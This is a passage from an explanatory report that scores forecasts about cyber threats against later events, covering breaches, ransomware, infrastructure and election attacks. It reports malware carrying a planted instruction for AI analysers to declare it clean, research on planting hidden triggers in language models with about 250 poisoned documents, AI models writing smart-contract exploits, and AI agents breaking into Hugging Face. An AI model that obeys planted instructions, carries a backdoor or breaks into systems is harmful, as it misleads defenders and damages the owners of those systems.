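Criminals had tried something closer to Giles's example before he wrote. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

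Real attackers have also used evasion, though mostly against other kinds of AI. MITRE records that two people in China hijacked a camera feed to get past the facial recognition on a government tax system. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million through fake invoices. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described malware that contained an instruction for any AI model examining it to report that it had found no malware. This failed on the models Check Point tried.

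Few organisations were ready for such attacks at the end of 2019. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of 28 organisations, found that all of them considered the security of their AI important, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were prepared to assign staff to the problem. Poorly prepared organisations may also have missed attacks, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that attacks were rare.

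Poisoning has since become a concern for large language models, which learn partly from text that anyone can put online. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *A Small Number of Samples Can Poison LLMs of Any Size*. They found that about 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that made the model produce gibberish. The same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the larger one had learned from more than 20 times as much text. But in the malware example above, an attacker has to change a certain share of the labels, so a larger training set is harder to poison. The 2025 experiment was a proof of concept that tested a harmless effect on models much smaller than the leading ones.

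### Smart contracts and quantum computers

Smart contracts run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and hackers were already stealing from them when Giles made his list. Known thefts in 2019 included about $110,000 from EOSPlay, a gambling application. Later thefts were far larger, including about $610 million from Poly Network in 2021, most of which the hacker returned, and about $128 million from Balancer in November 2025. These thieves exploited mistakes in the contracts' logic, whereas Giles had called the transparency of blockchains the fundamental issue because it makes data hard to keep private. AI agents can now find such mistakes. In December 2025 Anthropic reported a simulation with 405 contracts that hackers had exploited since 2020, in which AI models produced working attacks on 207. Two models also searched 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws,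 worth $3,694 to a thief. The search cost $3,476 for one of the models, GPT-5, so the profit would have been small. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had succeeded at more than 70% of the attacks in their own test, compared with about a third for GPT-5.

No quantum computer is publicly known to have broken the encryption in everyday use. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a common form, 2048-bit RSA, would take fewer than a million quantum bits, down from 20 million in an estimate he co-wrote in 2019. The US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for encryption and digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers in August 2024. The security of two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

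On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model (The Record, December 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices with extra structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problems get larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic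 Security* (December 2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

### Verdicts on the four entries

The deepfake forecast came true later. Criminals may well have used cloned voices in 2019, but the Arup fraud is the first case in this report with good evidence. Fakes have also briefly moved a market and reached voters. Nobody has shown that one changed an election or caused a conflict between states.

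The forecast about attacks on AI defences barely qualifies as "borne out later". Someone fed misleading samples to security companies in 2020, but if that person turned out to be a researcher, the verdict would change to "not borne out". There is no public case of hackers poisoning a security company's model so that it classified malware as safe.

Hackers stole from smart contracts in 2019, as Giles had forecast. The forecast was safe, because he was describing thefts that had already happened, but the sums stolen later justified including it.

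The forecast about quantum computers did not come true. Giles had acknowledged that the threat might be years away, and he was right that cars and financial records needed protection long before it arrived.

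## Data breaches, infrastructure attacks and election hacking

In most of the six remaining entries, Giles forecast whom hackers would attack next. None of the six depended on AI or any other new technology.

### Data brokers and other breaches

Marc Goodman expected data brokers to be especially popular targets. He called them unregulated and, in the text that Cybint reprinted, warned that "when one leaks, all hell will break loose".

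A data broker did leak personal data within six months of Giles's forecast. In June 2018 Vinny Troia, a security researcher, found about 340 million records from Exactis, a marketing-data company in Florida, on a server that anyone on the internet could open. About two-thirds of them described consumers, with details such as religion, smoking habits and pets, but no Social Security or credit card numbers. Exactis secured the server after Troia alerted the company. Nobody has shown that criminals copied the data before then, and no one has traced a wave of fraud to it.

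Goodman had forecast that hackers would go after data brokers. Exactis is weak evidence for this because the company left its data exposed. The best-known breaches of 2018 were at other kinds of company. A privacy adviser at NordVPN, summing up the year for eWeek, named Facebook, Google, Quora and Marriott.

Marriott's was the largest of the four thefts. The hotel company announced in November 2018 that hackers had copied the guest database of its Starwood chain. It first estimated that up to 500 million guests were affected, then lowered the figure to at most 383 million records. The stolen data included more than five million unencrypted passport numbers. But the hackers broke in during 2014, so the case shows little about what they chose to attack in 2018.

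Whether 2018 was worse than 2017 depends on the measure. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, counted 1,244 breaches in 2018, 23% fewer than the year before, but the number of sensitive records exposed more than doubled, from 198 million to 447 million. Without the Marriott breach, that number would have fallen to about 64 million.

A theft that fits Goodman's forecast much better came to light in 2024. Hackers had taken the files of National Public Data, a Florida company that sold background checks, apparently in December 2023. A seller offered them for $3.5 million in April 2024, and by the summer much of the material was free online. The files had 2.9 billion rows, a figure that many headlines wrongly gave as the number of people affected. One person could appear in many rows, and the files held an estimated 272 million different Social Security numbers. The company filed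 for bankruptcy that October. In January 2025 hackers posted a sample of phone-location data from another data broker, Gravy Analytics.

Breaches at other organisations also continued. In October 2026 Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported that a group of activists had claimed responsibility for obtaining personnel records from the US Department of Homeland Security.

Calling data brokers "unregulated" was too strong even in 2018. Federal law had long covered companies that sell reports for decisions about loans or jobs, and in May 2018 Vermont became the first state to make data brokers register and meet security standards. California went further, requiring brokers to start processing deletion requests from a single state website in August 2026. But in May 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator withdrew a proposal that would have brought many more brokers under the rules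 for credit reports. Americans' protection from brokers still depends heavily on the state they live in.

### One break-in, many clients

In both lists, Giles warned about companies that hold data or run computers for others. If hackers lock a hosting company's servers, all its customers can lose their files at once. Managed service providers install software on their clients' computers so that technicians can repair and update them remotely. That software usually has full control of each machine, so hackers who take over a provider's controls can send out ransomware the way technicians send updates.

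On 18 January 2018, 16 days after Giles's first list came out, ransomware disabled cloud services that Allscripts, a US health technology company, hosted for about 1,500 medical practices. On Christmas Eve, ransomware hit Data Resolution, a much smaller hosting company with about 30,000 business customers.

Cloudhopper (often written Cloud Hopper), Giles's example in the 2019 list, was espionage. He described the method correctly, but he seems to have merged two campaigns when he gave the number of victims as 45. According to the US indictment of December 2018, the same group had attacked more than 45 technology companies in the United States since 2006. Cloudhopper was a separate campaign against service providers that began in about 2014. The hackers used one provider to reach clients in at least 12 countries.

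Criminals used the same method in August 2019, when ransomware struck 22 local governments in Texas on one morning. The mayor of Keene, one of the towns, said the attackers had come in through the company that managed its computers. Many small towns relied on such companies, the mayor said, because they could not afford their own technical staff. The attackers demanded $2.5 million in total, and none of the towns is known to have paid. By October, the security company Armor had counted 13 service providers that ransomware gangs had attacked that year.

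In July 2021, a criminal group called REvil used flaws in Kaseya's remote-control software, which many service providers use, to get into the servers of about 60 providers. It then sent their clients ransomware that looked like a routine update. Between 800 and 1,500 businesses lost access to their files. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, had to close most of its 800 shops because the tills stopped working.

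Giles thought hackers were more likely to target smaller providers than giants such as Amazon and Google, although he wrote in the list reprinted by CITI IO that the giants were not immune. The Texas and Kaseya cases support him, but Cloudhopper does not. Reuters reported that Cloudhopper's victims included Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM, which Giles had named in 2018 among the companies that "won't be easy to crack". IBM said it had no evidence that the hackers had taken sensitive company data.

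A 2023 attack on Microsoft is a clearer test. Hackers linked to China obtained one of the company's digital signing keys and used it to forge the credentials that prove who a user is. They read e-mails at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. A government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Spies have had good reason to spend months attacking a large provider, although criminals who want quick ransoms have mostly found smaller ones easier.

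A customer can also lose data without any break-in at its cloud company. In 2019 a former Amazon employee exploited a firewall that Capital One had set up badly and copied data on about 106 million people, which the bank kept on Amazon's servers. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents broke into the host itself, Hugging Face.

### Office computers and physical equipment

In his entry on cyber-physical attacks, Giles grouped ransomware with hacks on power grids and transport. A year later, in *Triton is the world's most murderous malware, and it's spreading*, Giles (2019) described a more dangerous kind of attack, in which hackers took control of the safety systems at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware* names the plant as Petro Rabigh.

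Such a plant has ordinary controls that run the process and separate safety controllers that step in when conditions become dangerous, for example by opening a valve to release pressure. The Triton malware gave the hackers remote control of the safety controllers. According to Giles, the worst outcome could have been an explosion or a release of toxic gas. To cause such a disaster, the hackers would have had to disable the safety controllers and then use other software to make the equipment malfunction. But a flaw in their code set off a safety shutdown in June 2017. The plant's staff blamed a mechanical fault, and the owners called in investigators only after a second shutdown in August.

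US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over Triton. They alleged that he had also tried and failed to hack a US company with similar refineries in 2018.

The best-known infrastructure attacks since Giles's first list differ in how close the hackers came to equipment of this kind.

| Attack | What the hackers reached | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| City of Atlanta, March 2018 | Office computers | No known effect on the water supply, though courts and online bill payments stopped |
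| Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer, March 2019 | Office computers and some computers in its plants | Some plants stopped, and others switched to manual operation |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Office computers | The company itself shut its fuel pipeline for about five days |
| Polish energy system, December 2025 | Control equipment at about 30 wind and solar sites, and the network of a heat and power plant | Operators lost remote contact with the sites, but power and heat kept flowing |

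Atlanta refused to pay a ransom of about $51,000 and faced recovery costs that officials estimated in the millions. WatchGuard also listed Baltimore among the US cities that ransomware hit in 2017 and 2018. The Baltimore attack, in March 2018, came closer to a physical effect because it disabled automated emergency dispatch, so staff had to relay calls by hand for about 17 hours. But 2017 had been a worse year because, besides Triton, the malware WannaCry had stopped car factories and NotPetya had shut container terminals.

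The Colonial Pipeline attack showed that hackers can cause physical disruption without touching pipeline equipment. The pipeline carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and when the company shut it as a precaution, petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which the US government recovered roughly half. Giles had forecast ransomware that would hijack vital systems and threaten havoc unless the owners paid. The attack came close to that, although the hackers had locked only the company's office computers.

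Attackers have also interfered with equipment directly. In January 2024 malware that sent false commands to heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, left about 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days. In Poland the following year, attackers damaged control devices, leaving some unusable. They also tried to wipe computers at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people, but security software blocked them. Investigators blamed Russian state hackers, though they disagreed about which group. In October 2026 Nextgov reported that officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at US military bases. If they are right, Iran targeted equipment far less protected than a power grid.

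Giles's remark about older planes, trains and ships came partly true in 2018. In June the British firm Pen Test Partners showed weaknesses in ships' electronic charts. In August Ruben Santamarta of the security company IOActive showed that he could reach satellite equipment on airliners from the ground, but he found no way to affect the planes' flight controls.

Giles also worried that hackers who hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency might disrupt hospitals and airports. Symantec blocked about four times as many mining attempts in 2018 as in 2017, but the monthly number fell by half during 2018 as cryptocurrency prices dropped. Coinhive, a service behind much of the mining in web browsers, closed in March 2019. Criminals still use hijacked computers and cloud accounts for mining.

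### Voting systems

In February 2019, the US government said there was no evidence to date that any foreign government or agent had had a "material impact" on the security of election or campaign systems in the 2018 midterms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Attorney General and Secretary of Homeland Security Submit Joint Report* (2019). The joint report itself stayed classified. CyberScoop's *Democrats ask Trump administration to publish 2018 election security report* quotes Representative Jim Langevin, who wanted a public version because he thought voters could not have confidence in the system without transparency.

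Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, asked how the government could know this without examining voting machines for signs of hacking. He had made the same objection about the 2016 election, complaining that nobody had carried out forensic checks of the machines, according to Raw Story's *No one knows if Russia changed 2016 vote counts* (2017).

The Department of Homeland Security (2019) replied in June, listing the kinds of evidence it could draw on, such as intelligence, FBI investigations, sensors on election offices' networks and anomalies found in audits. It did not mention any forensic examination of machines used in the election. Wyden had also asked how many machines ran software with known security flaws, and the department answered that states and localities held that information. It added that the finding covered elections for Congress but not for state or local offices.

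Wyden was right about the gap, since a network sensor cannot detect tampering inside a voting machine that is not connected to the network. His objection means the finding rests partly on an absence of warning signs, though it is not evidence that anyone tampered with the machines.

Paper ballots offer a better check. Suppose malicious software changed one vote in 100, and officials compared 500 randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's records of them. The chance of finding at least one mismatch would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Many real audits are less thorough. In 2018, five states still used machines without paper records almost everywhere, so this check was impossible there. America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that by October 2026 about 99% of voters could expect a paper record and every state had audits. It also noted that nobody had ever shown an altered vote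 in a US election.

Hackers have had more success with voter rolls, another target Giles named. US prosecutors alleged that in 2020 Iranian hackers downloaded information on more than 100,000 voters from one state's system. The hackers then sent threatening e-mails to voters but did not change any votes.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security* reported activity by suspected Chinese hackers and claims of attacks by pro-Russian hackers in 2022, but no evidence that they had prevented voting or changed votes. Foreign hackers did get into some campaign systems. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the Center for Internet Security had called 2024 the most cyber-secure election in US history. The center had a stake in that judgment because it ran the threat-sharing service it credited with helping.

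The Trump administration cut off funding for that service in 2025. The main federal plan for protecting the 2026 midterms came out only 40 days before the vote, and local officials told the Associated Press they had already looked for help elsewhere (*Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go*, 2026). Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the federal cybersecurity agency would be largely absent on election day.

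The most disruptive attack before the vote hit campaign finance reporting rather than voting. The Federal Election Commission took its electronic filing system offline for nearly 41 hours to contain the attack, and the outage hid late spending by big donors, according to Kopecki (2026) in *Cyberattack concealed political spending by big donors before US midterm elections*. The commission does not run polling places or count ballots, as Silverman (2026) noted in *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt*.

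A surge of traffic temporarily took down an online map of ballot drop boxes in Washington State. KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026) reported that Steve Hobbs, who oversees the state's elections, called it a cyberattack. The map shows voters where to leave their ballots and is not used to count them.

Other reports from election day on 3 November described failed attempts and ordinary faults. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, wrote that analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9.30 that evening. DiMolfetta (2026) also reported, in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, that equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims of Democratic interference. Verified Voting's president said in *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election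 Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026), a statement made as polls closed, that millions had voted "safely and mostly without interference", but that officials still had to finish counting and carry out audits. These early reports are provisional, since the government took three months to publish its finding on the 2018 election.

### Verdicts on the six entries

The forecast of more huge data breaches came true in 2018, if "more" means further breaches, which is how the entry reads. That would have been a safe prediction in any year. Goodman's narrower forecast about data brokers was riskier and came true later, with the National Public Data breach.

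Giles's forecast of ransomware in the cloud also came true in 2018, though only in a few known cases, and the larger attacks came later. The forecast was fairly safe because ransomware was already spreading to every kind of organisation that might pay.

Giles's forecast of attacks from the computing cloud came true in 2019 with the Texas case and other attacks through service providers. He knew that such attacks had begun, so he could safely predict another. He deserves more credit for expecting them to grow quickly, as the Kaseya attack showed. His view that smaller companies would be the likelier targets is right for attacks by criminals but not for those by spies.

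Giles's forecast of cyber-physical attacks came true after 2018. Ransomware attacks on public bodies were a safe prediction for any year, but the known attacks of 2018 mostly affected only office computers, and there had been more physical disruption in 2017. The later attack on heating in Lviv is the clearest example of what Giles described.

Giles's forecast of cryptocurrency mining on hijacked computers came true in 2018, but the same forecast would not have been safe in every year. Security Magazine's *The Biggest Cyber Threats to Watch Out for in 2019* (2018) reported that the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, still listed such mining among the biggest threats for 2019. Giles left it off his 2019 list, and Coinhive closed two months later.

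The election entry is too vague to score, because it would have been true whether or not anyone hacked the vote. Giles could safely have predicted in any year that hackers would probe election systems, but a prediction that they would change votes would so far have been wrong.

Like Giles, other forecasters chose safe subjects. Security Boulevard's *The top 19 security predictions for 2019* (2019) noted that breaches, ransomware and infrastructure hacks had all occurred in 2018 "as predicted", and that many of the industry's forecasts for 2019 were repeats.
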